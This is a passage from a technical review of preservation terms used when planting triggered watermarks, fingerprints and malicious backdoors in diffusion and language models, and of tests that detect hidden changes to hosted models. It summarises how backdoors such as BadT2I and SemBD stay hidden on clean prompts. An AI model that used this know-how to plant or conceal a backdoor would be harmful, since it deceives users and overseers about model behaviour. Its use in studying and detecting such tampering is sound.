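This is 0.19δ at t = 1 and 0.02δ at t = 250. Guidance probably compensates for much of the difference. Only the prompted prediction contains the trigger, so a guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies these shifts by 7.5, to about 1.5δ and 0.15δ. The measured bit accuracy is consistent with this, rising from 96.69% at a scale of 5 to 99.24% at 7.5 and 99.53% at 10. Wang and colleagues report no scale below 5, so the mark could be much weaker in a service that uses little guidance.

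The third term protects some steps more than others. Like SingleInsert's loss, it weights each squared noise error by (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t, which is about 0.0002 at t = 2 and 12 at t = 500 on the schedule of Ho, Jain and Abbeel. The path bound does the opposite, giving the largest weights to the last sampling steps, where t is small and the model learns the watermark. The supplement to *SleeperMark* describes a training schedule that partly offsets this imbalance by first picking step t with a frequency proportional to 1/t and later picking all steps equally often. The schedule was meant to speed up learning, and triggered images still had visible artefacts after the first stage alone.

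### Fidelity on ordinary prompts

Wang and colleagues compared SleeperMark with AquaLoRA, Stable Signature and WatermarkDM. WatermarkDM is an earlier method that trains the model to produce one particular picture in response to a trigger, and its preservation term is an L1 penalty on changes to the weights. The table shows their results for ordinary captions on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A higher CLIP score means that an image matches its prompt better.

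| Method | FID | CLIP score | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 16.24 | 31.57 | – |
| Stable Signature | 16.55 | 31.59 | 0.017 |
| AquaLoRA | 16.86 | 31.15 | 0.176 |
| WatermarkDM | 19.07 | 30.17 | 0.279 |
| SleeperMark | 16.72 | 31.05 | 0.108 |

SleeperMark changes ordinary images less than the other two methods that alter the denoising network, with a DreamSim score of 0.108. These images are not supposed to carry a message, so perfect training would give a score of 0, and the whole 0.108 is a side effect. The score is also six times Stable Signature's, even though Stable Signature marks every image.

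Part of the 0.108 may not be drift, but FID and CLIP score also got slightly worse over 30,000 captions. Wang and colleagues didn't estimate the total variation distance. It could still be much smaller than Stable Signature's, because SleeperMark's ordinary images don't need to carry a detectable mark.

WatermarkDM's results suggest that a weight penalty preserves images less well than prediction matching does. But the comparison is confounded because WatermarkDM trains the model to produce an entire unrelated picture, while SleeperMark trains it to add a faint offset. A different penalty strength might also have preserved images better.

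The triggered and ordinary behaviours don't conflict in theory, but training one can affect the other because they share weights. When Wang and colleagues raised the time threshold above 250, which lets the watermark enter earlier, bit accuracy improved little and DreamSim got noticeably worse. Increasing η had a similar drawback. They trained only the attention weights in the U-Net's up blocks, which build the output back up to full resolution, because training the down blocks changed ordinary images much more.

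AquaLoRA's tests used only samplers that are normally deterministic, while SleeperMark's also included one that adds noise at every step. With that sampler, SleeperMark's DreamSim score was 0.129, compared with 0.084 to 0.114 for five other samplers. The added noise therefore made the visible change somewhat larger.

On DeepFloyd, a model that generates a small image and then enlarges it, Wang and colleagues put the mark in the first enlarging stage. The DreamSim distance was only 0.018, and FID rose from 12.91 to 13.03. AquaLoRA had a DreamSim distance of 0.020 when applied at the same stage. These results support the evidence from DistSeal that a watermark can leave composition almost unchanged if it is added late enough in generation.

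### Persistence under later fine-tuning

SleeperMark's main advantage is that its watermark survives when someone adapts the model. Wang and colleagues tested three common adaptations: a LoRA trained on about 1,200 cartoon images, DreamBooth, and ControlNet, which adds a second image input, such as an outline drawing. The table gives the true positive rate at a nominal false positive rate of one in a million.

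| Later training | Steps | AquaLoRA | WatermarkDM | SleeperMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.980 | 0.883 | 0.999 |
| LoRA, rank 20 | 200 | 0.001 | 0.742 | 0.998 |
| LoRA, rank 20 | 2,000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.992 |
| LoRA, rank 640 | 200 | 0.000 | 0.138 | 0.997 |
| LoRA, rank 640 | 2,000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.980 |
| DreamBooth | 200 | 0.032 | 0.889 | 0.999 |
| DreamBooth | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.210 | 0.934 |
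| ControlNet | 50 | 0.000 | 0.872 | 0.998 |
| ControlNet | 20,000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.955 |

After 2,000 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, the model could draw in the cartoon style and still responded to the trigger. DreamBooth damaged SleeperMark the most, probably because it updates every weight in the denoising network.

These rates apply to single images, so they may exaggerate the loss of a weak mark. If fine-tuning reduced bit accuracy to 70%, only about 1% of images would reach the 41-bit threshold. But an owner who could generate 100 images from the suspect model might still show a strong match by pooling their bits, provided that images from unrelated models have no consistent bias towards the message. A rate of 0.001 therefore doesn't prove that AquaLoRA's message is gone, though a single image is no longer enough to detect it. For SleeperMark, a single image is almost always enough.

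#### AquaLoRA's own test

Feng and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about AquaLoRA. In their fine-tuning test, removing the watermark meant losing the model's "preference", apparently the customised style that made it worth copying. This is compatible with the results in the table, because the two tests involve different users. Feng and colleagues considered a thief who wants to keep the customised model as it is, whereas someone who trains a cartoon LoRA on Stable Diffusion wants to change the style anyway, so losing the old one does not deter them.

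The ControlNet results are harder to reconcile. Feng and colleagues found that AquaLoRA's mark survived when they added ready-made ControlNets and LoRAs to a marked model. In Wang and colleagues' newer test, the mark disappeared within 50 training steps, although the model needs up to 10,000 steps to learn to follow outlines, according to the supplement to *SleeperMark*. ControlNet training normally freezes the original network and trains added layers that have no effect at first. If Wang and colleagues did the same, such a rapid loss is surprising, and something in their set-up may have put AquaLoRA at a disadvantage. They also ran AquaLoRA with one fixed message instead of the random messages used in its original training.

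### Why the trigger may survive

In the supplement to *SleeperMark*, Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns the trigger's function separately from image content. WatermarkDM trains the model to produce one specific picture, much as DreamBooth trains it to produce one specific dog, so learning new subjects and styles can interfere with the watermark. SleeperMark's trigger adds the same offset whatever the rest of the prompt describes, while the preservation term keeps the meaning of ordinary prompts unchanged. Fine-tuning on new content should therefore have little effect on the trigger.

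Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the marked model on photographs and compared each weight's change with its earlier change during watermarking. They averaged the ratio of the new change to the earlier one across each layer, so a negative average meant that fine-tuning worked against the watermark. Negative averages occurred mainly in layers that watermarking had changed little, and they attribute the watermark's survival to this.

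This evidence is weak because dividing by a small change produces a large ratio. Layers that watermarking barely changed would tend to have the most extreme averages, positive or negative, even if later fine-tuning affected every layer alike. A better test would be to drop the preservation term, or make the offset depend on the picture, and see whether the mark became more fragile. Wang and colleagues report neither experiment.

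A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning data almost never contain the trigger. Training on unmarked images therefore directly teaches the model to drop a mark that belongs in every image, but not one that appears only with the trigger.

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) provide good evidence for this explanation in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. One of their backdoors puts a small fixed picture in the corner of triggered images, and it remained effective after 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. When they added the trigger to some of the captions in its usual position, without altering the images, the backdoor quickly disappeared. It weakened more gradually when they put the trigger in random positions. An owner's watermark could be vulnerable in the same way if someone learned the trigger.

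However, Wang and colleagues gave WatermarkDM the same trigger string, so rarity can't fully explain SleeperMark's advantage. Content-independence may account for the rest, but the size of the change and the scoring could also matter. SleeperMark's detector tolerates seven wrong bits, while WatermarkDM's checks how closely a whole picture resembles the target.

Trigger length also affects persistence. Wang and colleagues tried strings of 2 to 14 characters and found that longer ones survived 5,000 steps of LoRA training better, with a slight increase in DreamSim.

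Persistence also depends on how the next user trains the model. The DreamBooth tests included DreamBooth's own preservation loss. Without it, SleeperMark's bit accuracy fell much faster, and after 600 steps the model mostly repeated its few training pictures. Wang and colleagues argue that a watermark hardly matters in a model that has lost so much ability. This is reasonable for a general image generator, but a thief who wanted pictures of only one subject might still find the model useful.

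### Preservation terms in malicious backdoors

Like SleeperMark, Zhai and colleagues' BadT2I framework uses prediction matching on prompts without the trigger. The main practical difference is that BadT2I compares predictions on captioned images from the web rather than on images generated by the original model.

The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an FID of 12.97. Across eight backdoors, which added a picture, replaced an object or changed the style, FID on clean prompts ranged from 12.75 to 13.44. Zhai and colleagues also tried replacing the matching term with ordinary training on a mixture of altered and unaltered images, which gave a worse FID at every setting they tried. This is further evidence that matching works better than ordinary training on outside images, at least as measured by FID.

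Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, change only the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into the embedding that guides the U-Net. Their preservation loss compares the embeddings of clean prompts:

L_keep = −(1/n) · Σ_i cos(E_0(c_i), E_θ(c_i))

where E_0 and E_θ are the original and modified encoders, and cos is the cosine similarity. If a prompt's embedding stayed exactly the same, the distribution of its images would too, because the rest of the model is unchanged. The cosine doesn't quite enforce this. It compares only directions, so the embeddings (1, 2) and (2, 4) count as a perfect match.

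Struppek and colleagues planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder. When the backdoors replaced the whole prompt, FID improved as more were added. But the same encoders became slightly worse at matching photographs to class names, a task on which the original encoder had scored 69.82%. So a better FID did not mean that the encoder was closer to the original.

#### Preservation in a linear layer

A more recent backdoor, SemBD, responds to the meaning of a sentence instead of a fixed string. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) edit the matrices W_k and W_v, which pass the text embedding into the U-Net. Their preservation loss compares the edited matrices with the originals:

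L_keep = Σ_j (a_k · ‖W_k c_j − W_k,0 c_j‖² + a_v · ‖W_v c_j − W_v,0 c_j‖²)

The constants a_k and a_v weight each part, and each c_j is the embedding of a text fragment from a sentence that expresses the trigger's meaning. The loss contains no ordinary prompts.

Including a wide range of ordinary prompts would create a conflict, because these matrices are linear. If embeddings had two dimensions and the edit left the results for (1, 0) and (1, 1) unchanged, the result for their difference, (0, 1), could not change either. More generally, an edit that changes no results for vectors spanning the embedding space must be zero. A backdoor in these matrices therefore has to affect some directions that ordinary prompts may also use. A full U-Net is not linear in the prompt, so it doesn't have this restriction.

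#### Comparing the damage

Chen and colleagues tested several backdoors, including VillanDiffusion, on clean prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared images from the original and modified models using LPIPS, which measures the visual distance between paired images and is 0 when the images are identical.

| Model | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.49 | 26.44 | 0.00 |
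| Rickrolling | 24.81 | 26.92 | 0.18 |
| BadT2I | 24.43 | 27.09 | 0.23 |
| SemBD | 23.83 | 25.32 | 0.33 |
| VillanDiffusion | 24.48 | 26.45 | 0.67 |

SemBD has the best FID in the table, but its images match their prompts less well than the original model's do, and they differ from the original's images more than Rickrolling's or BadT2I's do. This may be because SemBD's preservation term never compares the two models on ordinary prompts, but the methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

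VillanDiffusion's results are ambiguous because FID and CLIP score barely moved, while LPIPS was by far the highest in the table. Fine-tuning may have changed the images greatly in ways that FID and CLIP score miss, or it may have changed them about as much as a new random seed would. To tell which, Chen and colleagues would have needed to measure LPIPS between two sets of images generated by the original model with different seeds, similar to the control that Laria and colleagues used for DreamBooth.

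Side effects can accumulate when several people modify the same model, even with a term that keeps each change small. *Awakening the Hydra* simulates eight attackers who fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another. With the method Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose, FID on clean prompts rose from 18.7 to 18.9 with 50 planted associations, 19.6 with 250 and 20.11 with 500. More associations probably also meant more training, so the increase may not come from the backdoors alone.

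### Why partial triggers need their own regularisation

A preservation term on ordinary prompts may not protect prompts that resemble the trigger. When Zhai and colleagues changed the trigger from an invisible character to the phrase "I love diffusion", the fixed picture also appeared for some prompts that contained only part of the phrase.

Training on triggered prompts can teach the model to respond to the word "love" alone rather than to the whole trigger phrase, since either response produces the new behaviour on those prompts. The preservation term should correct this, but only when the training prompts include "love" without the rest of the phrase, and such prompts may be too rare to affect the average loss much. A trigger that is a rare string needs less special treatment, because ordinary prompts seldom contain even part of it.

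Zhai and colleagues therefore changed the prompts in the matching term. They added some of the trigger's words to half of the prompts and placed the full trigger phrase away from its usual position in the other half. In the examples they show, partial phrases no longer activated the backdoor. The loss stayed the same, but it now compared the models on the prompts where they were most likely to differ.

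Wang, Zhang and colleagues use triggers that are meant to replace one object with another and to do nothing in prompts about anything else. They therefore include training examples in which the trigger appears in an unrelated prompt and the image is unchanged.

In SemBD, a partial trigger is a prompt that expresses only part of the trigger's meaning. If the trigger is a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, a prompt about a cat in a garden should produce a normal image. Without the preservation term, 77.78% of partial triggers activated the backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 80.85% did on Stable Diffusion XL. With the term at the strength Chen and colleagues chose, the rates fell to 3.04% and 5.72%.

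They built those test prompts from the same kind of fragments that the preservation loss uses. The protection was weaker on newly written prompts that left out one part of the meaning. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the backdoor activated 17.8% of the time without the scene and 14.5% of the time without the action. On Stable Diffusion XL, it activated 30.0% of the time without the scene and 37.8% of the time without the subject. None of 100 unrelated prompts activated it on either model, but a sample of that size only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3%.

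## Triggered fingerprints in language models

A fingerprint in a language model usually consists of a secret question and an answer that other models are unlikely to give. Like other rare triggers, these questions could in principle leave average drift close to zero, but training a model on thousands of them changes weights it also uses for other inputs. Owners therefore add a loss term that keeps the model close to the original.

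### Choosing the secret answers

A model's owner may need many fingerprints. Each test reveals a question to the suspected company, which can then block it. An owner who gives every customer a differently marked copy also needs different questions for each one. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore looked for a way to plant thousands of fingerprints.

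Each fingerprint question is the first 16 tokens of an ordinary English sentence, and the answer is the next token. Questions made of random tokens lowered benchmark scores less, but a host can easily recognise and refuse them.

Earlier methods paired each question with a random token. The original model may give that token a probability of less than one in a million, so training has to distort the distribution severely. Nasery and colleagues instead choose an answer that is uncommon but sensible:

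1. Compute the original model's probabilities for the token after the question, and sort them.
2. Set aside the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches 0.8.
3. Pick one of the next three tokens at random.

If the sorted probabilities begin 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the first three tokens add up to 0.85, and the secret answer is one of the next three. In the experiments, the chosen answers had an average probability of 0.014. Raising an answer from that probability to near certainty gives a reverse KL of about 4.3 nats on that question, compared with 13.8 nats for an answer that started at one in a million.

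The drawback is that an unrelated model is more likely to give a sensible answer by chance. Since the owner picks secretly among three tokens, an unrelated model matches with a probability of at most 1/3. For M questions and m matches, this gives

FPR ≤ exp(−(2/M) · (m − M/3)²)

If all ten answers match, the false positive rate is at most about 0.00014. With 1,024 questions, 512 matches lower that bound to about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. A large set of fingerprints can therefore identify a copy even after half have disappeared.

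### Data-mixing and weight averaging

Nasery and colleagues use two regularisers. Data-mixing is sample replay: about a quarter of the training data is text that the original model wrote. Weight averaging pulls the weights back towards the original after each training step:

θ̃_t = θ_t − η · ∇L_add(θ_t)

θ_{t+1} = (1 − ρ) · θ̃_t + ρ · θ_0

Here η is the learning rate, and ρ is 0.75 in the main experiments. If a weight was originally 1.00 and the training step raises it to 1.08, averaging reduces it to 1.02.

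This has the same effect as an L2 penalty on the distance from the original weights. Combining the two lines and subtracting θ_0 gives

θ_{t+1} − θ_0 = (1 − ρ) · (θ_t − θ_0) − (1 − ρ) · η · ∇L_add(θ_t)

Gradient descent with learning rate η′ on the penalised loss L_add + (μ/2) · ‖θ − θ_0‖² gives

θ_{t+1} − θ_0 = (1 − η′μ) · (θ_t − θ_0) − η′ · ∇L_add(θ_t)

The two updates are identical if η′ = (1 − ρ) · η and μ = ρ / ((1 − ρ) · η). With ρ = 0.75, averaging cuts the learning rate to a quarter of η and adds a penalty of strength 3/η. The same ρ therefore gives a stronger penalty at a lower learning rate, so a developer who changes either ρ or η has to reconsider the other.

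Averaging matches an L2 penalty exactly only under plain gradient descent. Nasery and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient for each weight, so the match in their experiments is only approximate. Averaging also shares the weakness of other weight penalties, which limit how far the weights move but not how much the outputs drift.

### How many fingerprints fit, and how many survive

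Nasery and colleagues planted up to 24,576 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B without a significant drop in its average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. When the fingerprints were English questions paired with random answers, the score fell considerably once there were more than 256.

The next table shows an ablation with 1,024 fingerprints. Survival is the share of secret answers that were still the model's most likely token after two epochs of fine-tuning on Alpaca.

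| Answers | Both regularisers | Benchmark score | Survival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8 |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9 |
| Uncommon but sensible | No | 58.0 | 97.1 |
| Uncommon but sensible | Yes | 61.1 | 77 |

Choosing sensible answers matters more than regularisation. Sensible answers alone raise the benchmark score by 14.5 points and more than double survival. Adding the regularisers raises the score by another 3.1 points but lowers survival by about 20 points. Survival probably falls because a regularised model gives each secret answer a smaller lead over the alternatives, so less further training is needed to displace it. The fingerprints that fine-tuning erased had lower probabilities beforehand, which is consistent with this explanation.

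The table only compares using both regularisers with using neither. In a separate test, Nasery and colleagues varied the strength of each and found that strong weight averaging was important for the benchmark score. They chose the settings without looking at fingerprint survival, so it isn't clear which regulariser makes the fingerprints more fragile.

Of 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% survived fine-tuning on Alpaca. Fine-tuning on mathematics erased fewer, perhaps because mathematical prompts are less like the secret sentences than Alpaca's prompts are.

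Adding a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the model) before the question can also hide a fingerprint. When Nasery and colleagues did this with 1,024 secret questions, the share of correct answers fell from 99.2% to 55.1%. Training with a variety of system prompts raised it to 98.5%. So even when the question is fixed, the model learns from examples which variations of the prompt should trigger the fingerprint.

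### A watermark on one subject

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of secret questions with a broad domain, such as anything written in French. The model puts a token-set watermark in its answers to French questions and is meant to answer all others as before. The owner tests for the watermark across many French answers pooled together, so detection does not require any particular answer to survive.

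They train the model by watermark distillation on the chosen subject and prediction matching on everything else. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of text on the chosen subject and a batch of other text.
2. On the subject text, compute L_add, the logit-based loss for watermark distillation, with the frozen original model as the teacher.
3. On the other text, compute L_keep = Σ_i Σ_v max(p_θ(v | x_<i) − p_0(v | x_<i), 0), where v runs over all possible next tokens.
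4. Update the weights: θ ← θ − η · (∇L_add + λ · ∇L_keep).

Gloaguen and colleagues describe L_keep as a variant of total variation (TV) distance that counts only increases in probability. At each position it equals the TV distance, because the total increase must equal the total decrease. In the three-token example from the background section, only the first token gains probability, and its gain of 0.1 equals the TV distance.

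The subject text came from Lucie, a training dataset that includes a lot of French. The other text was half Alpaca and half OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The penalty therefore compares the two models on outside text instead of on the original model's outputs.

The watermark is strong. It adds 4 to the scores of a quarter of the vocabulary, which multiplies the odds of choosing one of those tokens by about 55. If these tokens start with a total probability of 25%, they end with 95%. That change is a KL divergence of 1.1 nats for a single token.

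#### Detection power

To test a model, the owner asks 1,000 French questions, pools the answers and removes repeated token pairs. If n tokens remain and G of them are favoured, the test statistic is approximately

z = (G − 0.25n) / √(0.1875n)

A false positive rate of 0.1% requires a z-score of about 3.09. With 100,000 tokens, 25,423 favoured tokens would reach this threshold, compared with the 25,000 expected in unmarked text. A sample of this size lets the owner detect a shift from 25% to 25.4%, which is far too small to find in a single answer.

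Gloaguen and colleagues detected the fingerprint in every run on three models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. It also survived storage as 4-bit numbers, removal of half the weights and fine-tuning on French conversations. In the fine-tuning test, 100 questions were enough to detect it.

The secret-answer method of Nasery and colleagues did much worse in the same tests, usually failing after fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues used a stricter test than the method's original paper, requiring a whole reply to match instead of one token. They also used an outside dataset for data-mixing instead of samples from the original model.

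### Effects on the chosen subject and on others

Gloaguen and colleagues asked another language model to grade answers from 0 to 10. The table gives average grades before and after fingerprinting on French.

| Model | General questions | Mathematics | French questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.78 → 5.52 | 6.45 → 6.23 | 5.10 → 3.18 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.62 → 6.52 | 7.46 → 7.54 | 6.47 → 5.12 |
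| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.86 → 6.64 | 8.51 → 8.48 | 6.90 → 4.82 |

Most of the damage is in French, as intended. The drop on general questions is small, but it appears in all three models, so it may not be noise.

Accuracy on French benchmarks fell only from 0.64 to 0.63 for the largest model, which makes the damage look much smaller than the grades do. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, repeated the training and asked the model to write French stories. Benchmark accuracy again fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61, but perplexity rose from 4.63 to 28.27 and the average grade fell from 7.76 to 3.73. A multiple-choice test can miss this kind of damage because the model only has to rank the right option above the others.

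Hwang and colleagues also found that the figures Gloaguen and colleagues reported as perplexity were average entropies. Entropy depends on how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, while perplexity depends on the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, so a text full of badly chosen words can have high perplexity without unusually high entropy.

#### Leakage outside the subject

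Gloaguen and colleagues tested for leakage on a version of Qwen2.5 3B with a watermark on mathematics. They asked it 1,000 questions each about programming, medicine and general topics and found no watermark in the pooled answers. Because the pooled test can detect very small shifts, this is good evidence that the watermark didn't leak into answers to those questions. But they had trained this model without the L_keep penalty, so the penalty can't explain the result. In another test, removing L_keep from the French fingerprint lowered average benchmark accuracy only from 0.58 to 0.57.

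However, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) later found in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that close to 35% of texts from outside the chosen subject still had watermark p-values below 0.01.

About 1% of unmarked texts should have p-values that low. If the p-values are accurate, the lower bound from detection power gives an average TV of at least 0.34 on the prompts behind those texts. This is far from the zero drift that L_keep is meant to produce outside the subject. The earlier test doesn't contradict this result, since a watermark can be absent from answers to three sets of ordinary questions and still appear elsewhere.

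### Why the boundary of a subject is hard to control

L_keep is an average over sampled text, so, as with rare triggers, even large drift on an uncommon kind of prompt hardly affects it.

A simple model shows why drift may concentrate near the edge of the subject. Suppose g, between 0 and 1, measures how French a prompt is, and s(g) is the watermark's strength. Training requires s(1) = 1 on French text and s(0) = 0 on English text. Any curve between those two points minimises both losses, including one that reaches nearly full strength at g = 0.1. Prompts that mix languages, or are too short to have a clear subject, have values of g between 0 and 1.

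The watermarking rule doesn't help separate French from English either, because it favours tokens based only on the preceding token, and many tokens occur in both languages. When Gloaguen and colleagues asked questions in French but instructed the models to reply in English, the answers were mostly in English but still carried the watermark, though more weakly.

Leakage may also grow as the model writes. L_keep compares the two models after passages from existing datasets, but a deployed model continues its own text. If the model happens to choose several favoured tokens at the start, the passage begins to resemble watermarked text, which may strengthen the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues found support for this when they trained a small model to watermark only the text between an opening and a closing marker. The model's continuation had a slight watermark after a watermarked passage had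 closed, but none after an unmarked passage.

Using the original model's own text for L_keep would not fully solve this problem, because that text rarely contains the new behaviour. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) also analyses this weakness of forward KL. To catch leakage, an owner also has to examine the text that the fingerprinted model generates.

A single rare token is a more precise trigger than a topic. When Gloaguen and colleagues added a special token to the vocabulary as the trigger, they detected more than 95% of the watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and the model wrote almost no watermarked text without the token. With four such tokens, each linked to a different key, the detection rate averaged about 50%, and text written for one key sometimes set off the detector for another. So even exact triggers can interfere with each other when they switch on similar behaviours.

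### Newer fingerprints and their tests of harmlessness

Fingerprint developers usually call a method harmless if the model's benchmark scores stay about the same. Some 2026 work also tests for accidental activation or poor writing, but these tests still measure only some kinds of drift.

#### Training on near misses

In *DNF*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a two-part trigger to try to draw a sharper boundary between prompts that activate the fingerprint and those that don't. One part is a style, such as computer code or Shakespearean prose, and the other is a cue within it, such as an unusual variable name. The training data include prompts with only one part, paired with normal answers, similar to the treatment of partial triggers in image models.

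In a test of 10,000 ordinary prompts, three activated the fingerprint by accident. This rate is low, but few ordinary prompts contain either part of the trigger, so the test is weak evidence about prompts near the trigger boundary.

Xu and colleagues assessed harmlessness by averaging accuracy over five language tasks. On Mistral 7B, the average rose from 33.16% to 33.99% with the code trigger and to 33.84% with the Shakespearean one. An older fingerprint raised it to 35.58%. Like improved FID scores in image models, these increases are not evidence that the output distribution stayed the same.

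#### Edits that avoid protected inputs

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Driven Injection*, edit a few weight matrices directly and use a constraint in place of a preservation penalty. Let the columns of K_0 be the inputs that a matrix W receives when the model reads English and Chinese Wikipedia text. They compute a projection P onto the directions that these inputs hardly use, and restrict the edit to those directions:

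(W + ΔP) · K_0 ≈ W · K_0

A developer can't weaken this protection to get a stronger fingerprint, as they could with a penalty. But it covers only inputs similar to those in K_0. If the inputs in K_0 spanned every direction, no edit would be possible.

In a later step, Cui and colleagues shift the edit partly towards directions associated with the trigger's language to help the fingerprint survive. This weakens the guarantee because the second projection can undo the first, although they treat the protection as still in place. For example, an edit of (0, 1) has no effect on a protected input of (1, 0). Projecting the edit onto the direction (1, 1) turns it into (0.5, 0.5), which changes the output for that input by 0.5. The method gives the projected edit a weight of at most 0.25, so the change in this example would be at most 0.125.

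Averaged over three models, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 72.3%, and accuracy on a multilingual version rose from 67.1% to 67.3%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.96 to 8.13, which is an increase in loss of about 0.021 nats per token. If the original model had written that text, this increase would be the forward KL, or about 4 nats over 200 tokens. People wrote the text, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows that drift can be substantial when perplexity rises by 2%.

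Cui and colleagues used a more demanding test for accidental activation than *DNF* did. They made each trigger by replacing words in an ordinary sentence with words from other languages, then used the original sentences as test prompts. A fingerprint was activated by 0.3% of the prompts with plain wording and by none of those that put the sentence inside a question with a cultural theme.

#### Sparser watermarks

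Hwang and colleagues look for a subject watermark that damages the writing less. Adding 2 to the favoured tokens' scores instead of 4 still more than doubled perplexity, and adding 1 made the fingerprint undetectable after some of the modifications they tested. They point out that most text watermarks have to be detectable in a single text, while the owner of a fingerprint can pool many answers and so needs a signal at only some positions.

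One method raises a favoured token's score only if that score is already within a set distance of the highest score. The detector uses the original model to find the positions where the top two scores are close, and counts favoured tokens only there.

Hwang and colleagues prove that the choice of tokens can affect writing quality even when it doesn't affect drift, measured as KL divergence from the original model. Suppose one set contains a single token with a probability of 0.2, and another contains 20 tokens with a probability of 0.01 each. Adding the same number to the scores of the tokens in either set produces the same KL divergence and the same evidence for the detector. But the second set makes the model write tokens that were much less likely under the original model, so perplexity rises more.

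In their tests on several models, this restriction gave better text at the same level of detectability. Part of the improvement may come from lower drift, because the restriction leaves the distribution unchanged wherever no favoured token is close to the top. The rest may come from better placement of the changes, which KL divergence doesn't measure.

#### Fingerprints without training

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) presents a method that does not change the model's weights. The owner uses access to the original model to construct questions whose answers can identify it, then compares a suspected copy's answers with the original's. The method causes no drift, but the owner has to find distinctive behaviour that the model already has.

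## Testing a model for hidden changes

An owner who tests for a watermark or fingerprint knows the key or trigger, but a customer who is told that a model matches the original knows neither and may not know what kind of change to look for. How much the customer can find out depends on whether they have the original model to compare against and whether they can inspect the suspect model's weights or only see its outputs.

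### Comparing outputs

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a hosted language model with a reference copy by sending both the same prompts. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two replies from the reference copy to one prompt, z and z′ are two replies from the hosted model, and k counts the positions where two replies have the same token. If the models have the same output distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. To get a p-value, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets give an MMD at least as large as the original one.

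For replies of one token, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences in probability, which is 0.015 in the three-token example from the background section. For longer replies, the MMD adds up these sums over positions and ignores how tokens combine. Suppose one model writes "AA" or "BB", each half the time, and another writes "AB" or "BA", each half the time. The MMD between them is 0, although the TV is 1. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the test needs few samples. Counting only identical replies would avoid it, but would take more samples because long replies rarely repeat.

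The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a false positive rate of 5%, using 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of ten replies to each. The changes tested were a text watermark and several ways of storing the weights less precisely. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps at a low learning rate, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and tested with prompts that weren't code. A preservation term, which that training lacked, would presumably make the change harder to detect.

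Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 failed. One service was about as far from the reference weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But the test doesn't identify the cause of a failure. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and other settings, often without documenting them, so a tester who compares a service with a single reference set-up can mistake these choices for a different model.

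Complete substitution is fairly easy to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reports a test that used 250 requests and separated all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models from honest controls. Partial substitution is harder to detect because the differences are smaller. If a provider sends a random 10% of requests to a cheaper model, every difference in probability shrinks to a tenth of its value under complete substitution, and the MMD shrinks to a hundredth.

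#### Prompts on a knife-edge

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get much more information from each reply by choosing prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose a change to the weights raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is very hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the model divides scores by 0.001 before turning them into probabilities, so the odds become about 22,000 to 1 in that token's favor.

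Exact ties should be rare, but rounding and variation between runs make them common enough to find. Chauvin and colleagues asked for short replies to random inputs at temperature zero and kept the inputs that gave different answers. They found such inputs for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

Their test used five prompts and three new replies to each. On nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, it reached an AUC of 0.90, the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one. The test of Gao and colleagues reached 0.61 at the same cost. The new test's AUC was still 0.87 on models changed by a single step of fine-tuning. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) also reports detecting a single step, using the token probabilities that some services reveal.

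These results make it unlikely that a preservation term would hide fine-tuning from a tester who has samples from the original model. Even a score difference far too small to affect users can break a tie. But the test detects changes of any kind, including harmless updates and sometimes hardware changes.

### Why these tests miss rare triggers

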